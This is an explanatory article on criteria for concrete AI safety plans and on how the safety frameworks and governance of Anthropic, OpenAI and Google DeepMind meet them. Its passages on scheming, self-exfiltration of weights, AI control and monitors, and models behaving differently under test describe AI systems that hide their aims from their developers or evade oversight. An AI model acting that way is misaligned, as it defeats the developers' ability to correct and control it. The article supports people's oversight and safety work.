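# What makes an AI safety plan concrete: the criteria proposed in 2025 and how developers' documents meet them

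## The complaint of January 2025 and the documents it was about

An AI safety plan is a set of actions a developer intends to take to keep its AI systems from causing serious harm, together with reasons to think those actions will be enough. The most important plans are those of the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Several of these companies expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, within a few years. They also publish a great deal about safety, but in 2025 several researchers complained that none of it was a real plan for AGI arriving that soon.

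The complaint was about how closely developers specify their plans, not whether the plans would work. A plan is concrete if an outsider could later tell whether the company carried it out. A concrete plan may still be a poor one, but when a plan is vague, critics have trouble even establishing what it is.

### Hobbhahn's question

Marius Hobbhahn made an early and pointed version of the complaint in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), a blog post from January of that year. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, but he wrote the post in his own name. He asked what he should tell a hypothetical developer that fully believes it will build AGI by 2027 and will carry out any plan he gives it, as long as the plan causes no more than three months' delay.

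The offer rules out two easy replies, so he has to produce an actual plan. He cannot tell the company to wait until the science is better, because it will wait three months at most. He also cannot object that nobody there would listen, because it has promised to do what he says.

Hobbhahn did write a plan, though he thought little of it. The plan centers on models that write out their reasoning (their "chain of thought") in a form people can read and trust. To keep that property, he would have developers accept double the running cost in ordinary uses and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones. He also called for close monitoring of what models reason and do, better tests, tighter security and much more research into how models come to deceive. He gave lower priority to work on the fundamentals of alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the aims its developers intend, because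 he judged it too risky to bet on a breakthrough in two or three years. He compared the result to fitting a car with brakes before anyone has considered seat belts or airbags. He invited readers to do better and suggested that a funder offer a prize.

He was bothered that the companies, which know far more and are building the technology, had published nothing more detailed. He argued that models were becoming capable enough that continuing without a clear plan was irresponsible.

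### Short timelines and automated AI research

"Short timelines" is the view that AI able to replace a top AI researcher could arrive within about two to three years. Hobbhahn set out his version year by year, taking it largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had argued for such dates for years. In the early rows, "elicitation" means getting the best performance from a model with good instructions, tools and supporting software.

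| Year | What Hobbhahn expected AI to do |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Machine-learning engineering tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, fairly reliably; tasks of 2 to 4 hours with strong elicitation |
| 2025 | Tasks of 2 to 4 hours reliably; with strong elicitation, now and then a modest piece of research, good enough for a conference workshop |
| 2026 | Tasks of 8 hours reliably; with strong elicitation, sometimes original research that a leading conference would accept |
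| 2027 | Replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of ability |
| 2028 | Work as 10,000 to 1 million automated researchers inside AI companies; become able to automate nearly every knowledge job |
| 2029 | Master robotics; become able to do more than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024 |
| 2030 | Operate in the billions, with superhuman general ability, throughout society, including politics and the military |

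The pace changes after 2027 because of automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do most of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. As long as people do this work, the supply of skilled people limits it. Once a model can do it, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow, and those copies improve the next model, which is then better at the same work. How far this loop would run is disputed. Hobbhahn cites Tamay Besiroglu, who argues that a hardware shortage might limit it, and replies that software improvements alone could plausibly take it far.

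The dates in the table are Hobbhahn's median guesses. He supported them by pointing to a decade of faster progress than most people had expected and to forecasts from the companies and their former employees, who had less reason to exaggerate. He also saw no remaining obstacle that looked fundamental. His case for having a plan doesn't depend on accepting these dates, because he thought anyone who considers the scenario more than 10% likely should want somebody to have prepared for it.

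By late 2026, AI progress had outpaced the table on the measure closest to it, the time horizon. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, defines this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which an AI should succeed half the time. According to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the longest horizon METR had measured on software tasks at the start of 2026 was about five hours. A model released two and a half months after the one that set that record reached roughly twelve hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's tests of public models showed the abilities relevant to AI research improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

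But Hobbhahn wrote "reliably," and succeeding half the time is not reliable. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon on real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The research institute Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the institute's standard for employees. The milestone in the 2026 row therefore came early on benchmark tasks but looks late on the untidy work inside a company.

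The 2027 row is still open, and the evidence on it changed sharply in the autumn of 2026. METR spent some months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the loop described above.) Based on that report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast of a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This forecast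 is close to Hobbhahn's step for the same year but does not independently confirm it, because Kokotajlo, Hobbhahn's main source, is one of the forecasters.

### The two minimum goals

Hobbhahn next named two things that have to be in place, at a minimum, when an AI can do a top researcher's job.

One is that the model's weights are secure. The weights are the numbers that store what the model learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Hobbhahn wanted protection at "SL4 or higher" by that point. The label comes from a five-level scale that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2024. At level 4, a developer can probably stop most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations, which are mainly those of states. At level 5, it can probably stop most top-priority operations by the very best of them.

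An outsider or an insider may steal a model's weights, or the model may copy itself to machines the developer does not control, which researchers call self-exfiltration. Most other safety work can then no longer be relied on, because nobody can guarantee that whoever runs the copy has kept the safeguards on. Hobbhahn included two further dangers under the same heading. Someone inside the company might retrain a model on a large scale without permission, and a rival who learned the company's algorithms might build an equivalent model without access to the weights.

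The other goal concerns scheming. A model schemes when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and hides this from them. Hobbhahn's condition is that the first AI to speed up research greatly, say tenfold, "isn't successfully scheming." A developer could meet this condition with a model that has no hidden aims, or with one that does, provided that people catch it or stop its schemes from succeeding. Stopping them is the purpose of AI control, an approach developed by Redwood Research, another safety organization. Developers who use it assume that the model is scheming and arrange its work so that it stays useful but can do little damage.

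He singled out the *first* such system because he expects developers to use it to make later systems safe. In his default scenario, one project or a handful, almost certainly in the United States and under government protection, keeps its best model from the public and sets it to work on safety. The model does a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than one year. The developer uses the results to make the next, stronger system trustworthy, then uses that system to do the same for its successor, and so on. If the first system is secretly working against the developer, the developer will base every later safeguard on its advice.

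Hobbhahn wrote that without both goals the default outcome is catastrophic. A commenter objected that this was too strong, since things might go well even with weaker security, if only by luck. Hobbhahn largely agreed, and replied that it was better to say that missing the goals means running a risk well beyond what he or humanity should accept. Another reader pointed out that the scenario leaves a lot to the companies. Because it assumes that governments will not react in time, the plan omits work on getting them to react, including demonstrations of dangerous abilities, briefings for senior officials and agreements about what trailing companies should do once a rival pulls far ahead. The reader still found the assumption reasonable. It explains why Hobbhahn addressed his question to developers, and why their documents are the place to look for an answer.

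### What developers publish, and why it did not satisfy him

The best known of these documents is the safety framework, a policy in which a developer links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework; Hobbhahn calls all such policies "RSPs," after Anthropic's. The developer picks a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or automating AI research, and describes the level of it that counts as a threshold. It tests its models as they improve, and when one reaches the threshold, stronger security or stricter limits on use have to be in place. Outsiders can then argue about whether a model has reached the threshold. For example, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded after METR's study of Anthropic that the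 company had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy.

A research agenda describes the technical problems that a developer's safety teams consider important and the approaches they favor. The teams write it mostly for other researchers and potential recruits. A company can follow its agenda and still not have solved the problems by the time it needs the solutions.

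Some of the frankest writing about what a company should do comes from employees speaking for themselves. Hobbhahn mentions a checklist by Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and a 2022 list by Holden Karnofsky. Hobbhahn found both inadequate given the stakes, but granted that neither author had meant to write a full plan. Such essays can be more candid and detailed than anything a company would sign because they do not bind the company.

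In a dated roadmap, the company itself sets target dates for safety work it intends to do, so that readers can compare them with the results. In a risk report, a developer describes what its current models can do, which safeguards it has in place and how much danger it thinks remains. Outsiders sometimes check such reports. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists reviews of developers' risk assessments among the organization's work. How much the public learns from these checks depends on the company's consent. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it might help competitors.

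In January 2025 Hobbhahn had mainly safety frameworks to go on. He thought that writing them had made companies better prepared and pushed them to show their reasoning. The frameworks let outsiders see roughly what a developer intended and object to it, which he considered well worthwhile even though some of the objections were mistaken. He also liked Anthropic's sketches of parts of a "safety case," a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough, for a higher tier of its policy.

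But he did not think the frameworks, at least in the versions he knew, were detailed enough, and his remarks on security give an example of what he found lacking. A developer probably could not put everything in RAND's level 5 in place within two or three years, so somebody has to decide what comes first. Some of the protections that a company will want when it automates its own research may take years to develop, so they will be ready only if the company starts early, even though they may not feel urgent until then. A framework can specify the safeguard that has to be in place when a model reaches the threshold without saying whether anyone has begun to build it.

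Hobbhahn did not think secrecy excused the gap either. He wanted companies to share the full plan with their own decision-makers first, and to tell them if it was not very developed. Outside experts should see it next, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. The public should get a version without the secrets, since AGI would affect nearly everyone. He expected public-relations worries to keep companies from publishing as much as he would like, but he was sure that even a cautious company could publish something much more detailed than Anthropic's policy.

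## Where the five criteria come from and what they mean

The details that critics wanted in companies' AI safety documents in 2025 come down to five: who acts, by when, with what resources, what changes if the evidence changes, and how much time the plan assumes. A company could add a lot of other detail without making its documents easier to check. The list combines what several critics asked for. None of them set out these five as a single list, and some mentioned a criterion only in passing. Two texts from July 2025 come close to having all five: a proposal for a contest and a European code written to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

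### Hobbhahn's criticisms of his own plan

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn described a better plan mostly by listing the faults of his own, chiefly that he had left his assumptions unstated. A better plan would set out where the risk comes from, how large it is, what the "safety budget" is and how much risk the developer will accept. He did not define the safety budget, but it is easiest to understand as all the compute, staff and money a developer will devote to safety, plus any slowdown or delay it will accept. The three months in his hypothetical offer are one item in that budget.

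He proposed fixing the budget at X and the risk at Y, working out which actions the budget allows, and estimating how much they reduce the risk compared with doing nothing. He expected the numbers to be rough but thought even guesses would be informative. He also wanted staff to know the figure for accepted risk. He wrote that employees should be aware if their company's leaders tolerate much more danger than the average employee does.

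Another fault was that Hobbhahn had piled up safeguards and hoped that together they would be enough. He would have preferred safeguards backed by strong evidence that they fail independently, or that one tends to work where another fails. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of a model's bad actions. Only 1% get past both if their misses are unrelated, but 10% do if they miss the same actions, which is no better than using one monitor. An outsider who sees only a list of safeguards can't tell which figure applies. Hobbhahn wanted experiments to find out, for example on whether a monitor that reads a model's outputs fails in the same cases as a simple probe of the model's internal activity.

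He also thought his plan was inconsistent, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months might well refuse to pay the higher running costs of readable reasoning too.

His demand about evidence appears in a passage on company culture. He doubted that any developer could build the culture he wanted in two or three years, so he picked out the part he thought mattered most, which was that leaders should agree on what evidence would make them pause development and actively look for it. A company that didn't look could keep its agreement by never running the test that would trigger a pause. He also asked researchers to work out in advance how to respond to signs of scheming, including when to do nothing, retrain the model or throw it away.

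Hobbhahn said less about owners and dates. He wanted each company to have a full team for building monitors and to give its security staff new models about three months before the public gets them. Both requests are fairly specific, but he never said that plans in general should name who is responsible and set deadlines. His year-by-year table gives dates for expected AI capabilities but not for developers' responses to them.

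### BlueDot's checklists

The owners and timelines criteria come from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot defines a plan as a set of proposed actions that answers the question "who does what, when, how and why?" The "why" covers both how the action serves the larger goal and why whoever takes it would want to. BlueDot avoids the word "strategy" because people often take it to mean a set of goals.

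It lists four properties that a plan needs, which spell SAFE, and five that are nice to have, which spell CRISP.

| Property | What BlueDot means by it |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | If people carry out all the actions, the world will be in a good state. The plan should deal at least with misuse, authoritarianism and loss of control. |
| Action-oriented | It consists of things people can do, and does not just describe events. |
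| Feasible | People could plausibly carry it out. This generally excludes plans in which important actors work against their own interests. |
| Encompassing | It covers every action needed, in all countries and over the whole period. |
| Clear | New contributors can understand it quickly, so it should probably be public. |
| Robust | It survives the failure of some of its parts. |
| Informed | It rests on evidence, and people can tell early on whether it is working. |
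| Specific | People can judge whether and how to contribute. Some who now work on AI safety should find that it has no role for them. |
| Positive | It aims at a good future as well as at survival. |

BlueDot Impact also wrote a prompt that anyone can use to have an AI model grade a plan against these properties. One question under "action-oriented" is whether the actions have "clear owners and timelines." Other questions are whether the necessary funding, talent and political support are plausibly available, and whether there is a backup if a key assumption proves wrong. In a companion post, BlueDot says the quantities planners should vary include the time left until transformative AI and the gap between the leading developers and their rivals.

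The checklist probably predates Hobbhahn's post. In BlueDot Impact's *How to construct a good AI safety plan*, a set of working notes with entries from December 2024, the staff already used the four SAFE properties to score ways of making a plan. They expected a plan built from existing high-impact careers to score high on action, feasibility and coverage but low on sufficiency. They expected a plan that started from the main categories of risk to score high on sufficiency but only medium on action.

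BlueDot meant its checklists for a plan covering the whole field of AI safety, so they need narrowing before anyone applies them to a company. No developer can write an "encompassing" plan in BlueDot's sense, because it does not control governments or its rivals. The companion post's milestones are also very broad. One is that controlling advanced AI becomes technically possible, and BlueDot suggests that different groups could "own" different milestones. In a developer's plan, the owner has to be an accountable person, post or body, and a milestone has to be a result that someone can check by a given date or before a model reaches a given ability.

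### Dickens on plans that depend on everything going right

Michael Dickens was less concerned with missing owners and dates than with plans that fail if a single assumption is wrong. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, which he began soon after April 2025 and finished about a year later, he calls these plans "depth-first." His example is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which he considered the best plan from any frontier company. By his count it depends on at least eight conditions:

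1. AI capabilities improve fairly predictably, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Google, or somebody else, can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out a model's dangerous capabilities if it has them.
5. Google can align the AI it uses for alignment research, or can easily spot that it is misaligned, or does not need it to be aligned.
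6. Google will in fact spend enough of its compute on alignment when it could do something more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment does not itself pose an existential threat.
8. An AI that is strong but not superintelligent can, in principle, solve alignment.

Dickens argues that the plan fails if any of these is false, and that all eight are much less likely to be true than any one of them. For instance, if each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be about 43%.

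He would prefer "breadth-first" plans, in which a developer takes actions X, Y and Z. X needs only condition A, Y only condition B, and Z only condition C, so the plan succeeds if any one of the conditions holds. If each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding, this plan has a seven in eight chance of success, compared with one in eight for a plan that needs all three.

The arithmetic makes breadth look better than it is if the conditions tend to fail together, which is the problem Hobbhahn raised about safeguards. Dickens acknowledges in a footnote that the joint probability of the conditions matters, not how many there are. One commenter on his post asked what a breadth-first plan could look like if an AI became vastly superhuman during a 16-hour training run with no warning, though the commenter thought the evidence on how AI improves counted against this scenario. Dickens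 also overstates how brittle Google's plan is. Tests that miss some dangerous capabilities would weaken the plan without necessarily ruining it. The plan already has some breadth, as he says, because Google intends to train its models not to pursue bad aims and, separately, to limit the harm if they do.

He asks the companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails. He also wants governments to require plans for each of a list of possible futures, such as faster and slower takeoffs of AI capability. A plan for a failed step is a conditional branch, which differs from the breadth in his X, Y and Z. Breadth means taking several actions from the start, while a branch means taking one action, watching for a particular piece of evidence and changing course if it appears. A branch takes fewer resources, but it works only if the evidence arrives while there is still time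 to respond.

The right response can depend on how much time there is. Dickens's example of a broad plan is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), in which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher consider four possible futures and how each might end well. They say that if American companies have a large lead over Chinese ones, the United States could halt development at home and use the lead to negotiate an international halt. With little or no lead, it would probably have to arrange a simultaneous pause with China.

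The same problem applies to a single company. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses to learn how to keep its later work below a fixed level of risk. A useful pause has to last long enough for that learning and end before the developer loses its lead. In one scenario, even a developer that paused immediately would need 35.5 months to learn this, but its lead allows only 12. Outsiders therefore learn little from a promise to pause unless they also know how large the developer's lead is. Ryan Greenblatt's Plans A to E, published in 2025, differ largely in how much lead time is available.

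### The contest for better plans

Hobbhahn had suggested a prize for the best short-timeline plan, and in July 2025 Peter Gebauer, who managed AI governance research at a program in Cambridge, proposed to run one. In *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans*, he asked for entries that assume AGI in two to four years and no major safety breakthroughs before then. The funding request, Manifund's *Contest for better short timeline AGI safety plans*, lists Google's document and Barnett and Scher's as his two models to build on.

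Gebauer wanted plans with four qualities:

- **Concrete.** A plan should ideally include things like sample timelines, team structures, estimated costs, priorities, ways of handling failures and the bottlenecks to carrying it out.
- **Modular.** Different organizations, such as companies, governments or coalitions, should be able to adapt it.
- **Forecast-aware.** It should assume short timelines but respond to developments that could change them.
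- **Counterfactually useful.** Even if nobody carries it out in full, it should improve people's understanding or reveal assumptions they had overlooked.

In his list of existing work he admired, he also praised clear lessons of the form "we should do y if z happens." He came closer than any other critic to all five criteria, although he scattered them through the proposal and made most of them optional. Describing a team structure is also weaker than naming an owner, because it can show which teams exist without showing who is responsible for a particular result.

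The proposal was a funding request with draft guidelines attached, so it is evidence of what Gebauer was looking for but not of how judges scored any plan. It is also a good example of the standard it sets. Gebauer named himself as the organizer, budgeted 15 hours a week for 26 weeks at $48.76 an hour, expected entries to close in late October, and described what he would do if nobody entered or the entries were bad.

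### Safety frameworks and the European code

Parts of the list were already familiar to people who write and grade safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) had proposed grading these frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 more detailed indicators. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies elements of such policies, including accountability, the timing of tests, and conditions under which a company would halt deployment or development.

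*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a more exact form of the conditional branch, adapted from established risk management. A developer sets both a precise capability threshold that triggers a safeguard and a measurable target for the safeguard itself, so that people can see whether it is good enough. Without the target, a company could respond to every trigger on time with a safeguard that barely works.

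The text closest to a single source is the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under Measure 1.1, a developer that signs has to describe in its framework:

- the points at which it will run additional tests, and why it chose them;
- the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each level of risk;
- when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest level its models have reached so far, with the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate;
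- how it divides responsibility for assessing and reducing risk.

That covers owners, branches and assumptions about time. Measure 8.1 extends the part on owners. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories define, assign and document responsibility at every level of the organization, including who oversees a risk and who owns it. Resources are covered less specifically. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model document for a hypothetical developer that draws mainly on the Code, has a heading for allocating "appropriate resources."

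The Code is weakest on dates. A signatory has to estimate when a dangerous capability will arrive, but Measure 1.1 does not require it to set a date for having the matching safeguard ready. A review due at least every 12 months partly closes this gap, since the developer has to look a year ahead and plan how to fix any likely failure to follow its framework. Even so, a company could forecast a dangerous model for next spring without committing to finish the safeguard by then, which is close to Hobbhahn's worry about security.

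### What "concrete" means

A plan can be concrete even if the only outsider who can check it is an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Concreteness also comes in degrees. For example, a company may describe its tests precisely but be vague about how it would respond to bad results.

People often run concreteness together with three other properties that a plan may have or lack separately.

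A plan is *sufficient* if carrying it out would keep the danger acceptably low. A specific, checkable plan can still be insufficient. For example, a company might promise that a named team will run a particular test on March 1, and anyone with access could confirm that it did, but the test might do very little for safety. BlueDot mocks plans that amount to "everyone will just cooperate." Universal cooperation might solve most of the problem, but such a plan includes no specific actions for anyone to take or for an inspector to check.

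A plan is *binding* if the developer can't drop it without consequences. The 2025 proposal *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* is concrete in places but not binding. It calls for a designated contact who carries out a pause when a member of the technical staff requests one, more senior approval for longer pauses, and a safety case presented to the board before training resumes. But it is advice for a possible future project, and no developer has to follow it. A commitment can also be binding but vague. Signatories to the European code commit to developing "appropriate" risk scenarios, in an appropriate number and level of detail, and it would be hard to say how few scenarios would break that commitment. The code is voluntary, as the European Commission explains, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the law behind it.

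A plan is *public* if anyone can read it. A company can publish a long plan that nobody can test. The fuller version that Hobbhahn wanted outside experts to see could be concrete even if it stayed confidential. Under the Code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it, so officials may be able to check things that other readers cannot.

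### An invented example

Suppose a developer publishes the sentence "We will improve monitoring," where monitoring means automated checks on what AI agents do inside the company. Almost any change to those checks would make the sentence true, including a slightly better dashboard.

With an owner added, the plan reads, "The head of internal security will improve monitoring." An outsider can now check whether that post exists, whether anybody holds it and whether the holder has the authority to change how the company uses its agents. The outsider also knows whom to ask if monitoring doesn't improve.

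With a date added, the commitment reads, "By June 30, 2027, the head of internal security will have monitors on every agent that can change our code. In a test by an outside team, they will catch at least 95% of planted attacks." Because the result is measurable, an outsider can check on that day whether the developer has met the commitment. The date would be of little use with the original wording, because nobody could say on June 30 whether monitoring had "improved."

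The plan can also state its resources: "The work will have 12 engineers and 3% of the compute we use to run agents." An outsider can then spot trouble well before the deadline. If the team has only four engineers in January, the company is already failing to carry out its plan, whatever it says about its progress. The figures also show what the company is willing to give up for this work.

Adding a branch commits the company to a specific response if it misses its target: "If the monitors miss the target, our agents will lose the ability to change code until the monitors pass a new test." Without this commitment, the company could miss its target and carry on. The branch lets an outsider check whether the agents lost their access. The company also decides what to do before it knows how inconvenient the result will be.

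The plan can also state a *time assumption*: "We assume that agents able to do most of our research will not arrive before January 2028." The deadline then has a margin of six months. If the company's own forecast moves to March 2027, an outsider can see that the monitors will arrive three months too late. Without the assumption, the plan would still seem on track, because the team is on schedule and has all its engineers.

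The finished version is concrete but may not be sufficient. Catching 95% of planted attacks could be far too little against a model that needs to succeed only once, or one that behaves differently in situations that look like tests. Still, the figure gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

More of the critics call for a statement of what should happen when the evidence changes than for any other part of this example. Dickens barely mentions owners, deadlines or budgets.

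| Source | Who acts | By when | With what resources | What changes with the evidence | How much time it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What's the short timeline plan?* | Only in examples, such as a monitoring team | Only in examples, such as early access for security staff | An explicit safety budget | Leaders agree on what would make them pause | AGI by 2027 and at most three months' delay |
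| BlueDot Impact | Clear owners | Clear timelines | Plausibly available funding, talent and political support | Backups if key assumptions fail | A quantity to vary, in the companion post |
| *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested | What a company does if a step fails | Different plans for different takeoff speeds |
| *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans* | Team structures | Sample timelines | Estimated costs | Lessons of the form "do y if z happens" | AGI in two to four years |
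| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Documented responsibility for each risk | Points for testing, but no date for finished safeguards | "Appropriate" resources | Safeguards for each level of risk | An estimate of when the next level arrives, with its assumptions |

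## Named owners and committed resources

A safety plan can name who does the work, such as building the monitors, who makes decisions, such as whether a model is safe enough to release, and who, if anyone, can stop the work even when management wants it to continue. A developer can define one of these roles clearly and leave another vague. In the invented example above, the head of internal security does the work, but the plan names nobody who could cut off the agents' access even if the chief executive objected.

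It helps if different people hold these roles. The people who build a safeguard know its weaknesses best, but they also have a reason to want it declared finished, and whoever runs the company has the most direct reason to avoid delay. A body with the power to stop the work is most useful if its members have neither motive.

### Who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether the assessment in each risk report is good enough and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. The company publishes a report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses before the two officials decide.

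The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, checks major contracts against the policy, interprets it where it is unclear and receives reports of violations. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. Because the officer approves development and release decisions, a refusal may amount to a veto, but an outsider can't be sure.

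OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns responsibility more clearly. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews test results, judges whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision.

The chief executive or a designee can reject the group's advice or decide without it. OpenAI writes that the group cannot "filibuster." The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any question the group has to decide.

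Google DeepMind spreads the responsibility over several councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous capability. The framework's examples are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. They are joined by "and/or," so one, two or all three might review a particular response. One of these bodies also has to approve the safety case before a model with such a capability goes on general release. An outsider with access could confirm afterward that a council had approved the release, but could not have known beforehand which council had to.

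### Who can stop the work

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make a decision before it reaches the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. However, the policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

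A veto makes sense here because every company in a race can make that argument. But whether the veto applies depends on how the company argues its case. If Anthropic justified the same decision in a risk report mainly by claiming that its own safeguards were good enough, the chief executive and the officer could approve it alone.

Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval when choosing reviewers. The reviewers publish their criticisms, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions, but they cannot block a release. An unfavorable review could still embarrass the company and give the board a reason to act.

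OpenAI's framework gives its board a broader power. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course, whatever argument the chief executive relied on. However, the framework does not require the chief executive to wait for the board, so a reversal could come after the model is in use.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026, criticized both OpenAI and Google DeepMind over who holds authority. The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This alone might change little, because the same leadership would still appoint the group every year and could replace members who had said no. Longer terms or appointment by the board would make the group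 more independent.

The institute recommended that Google DeepMind have clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. According to the institute, it was still unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Only the criticism of Google DeepMind is about concreteness. OpenAI has stated plainly who decides, but the institute thinks this person has too much power.

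### A person, a post or a committee

A plan can usually assign responsibility to a post instead of a named person, so that the responsibility passes to the next holder when someone leaves. Anthropic's policy identifies the Responsible Scaling Officer only by title, which is specific enough if employees, auditors and regulators can find out who the officer is. But outsiders learn little from a title if the post is vacant or its holder has no staff.

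OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not mention a head of preparedness and refers only to a "safety organization leader," so readers cannot tell from it whether anyone holds the post. In late December 2025, when the current version of the framework was eight months old, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported on a job listing for the post, whose holder would lead the framework's technical strategy and execution. The listing does not prove that nobody had been doing the job during those eight months.

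*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Readers cannot settle the matter from the Preparedness Framework because it gives neither the team's size nor its duties. A company could avoid such disputes by publishing a short, dated list of its main safety posts, with the holder of each and roughly how many people work for them, and updating it when something changes.

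Committees are better suited to deciding than to doing the work. Members with different expertise can catch one another's mistakes when they judge a safety case. But when a committee is responsible for building something, each member can assume somebody else is doing it. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by letting the chair make the group's final decisions, although it expects the role to rotate.

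OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. These assignments show a regulator which company to pursue, but not who has to finish a particular safeguard.

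OpenAI's document lists several posts, including the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer, but only to say that the people who hold them may propose changes to the document. The European code's rules on responsibility require more than that. However, OpenAI describes the document as the public summary of the framework that the code requires, so the full version, which goes to European officials, may assign each risk to a particular post.

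The Future of Life Institute saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so it was unclear who would do the safety work.

### The August 2026 alert rule

OpenAI has been more specific about emergencies. On August 18, 2026, a few weeks after a security breach involving its models, it published new rules for monitoring models during research and training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how an alert can lead to a pause:

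1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, which is a word or part of a word. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power.
2. The investigators examine what the model did with its tools, any reasoning they can read and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.
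3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system brings concerning activity to light.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it issues an alert of the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If these teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

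The last step is valuable because it settles in advance what happens if people are unsure. The training run stops unless somebody can show that the alert was a mistake, so a worried employee no longer has to persuade somebody to stop a costly run.

One of the two 30-minute periods is a target for issuing alerts, and the other limits how long the teams can spend checking an alert of the highest priority. If each took its full time, about an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, in Outlook Business, treats them as a single period.

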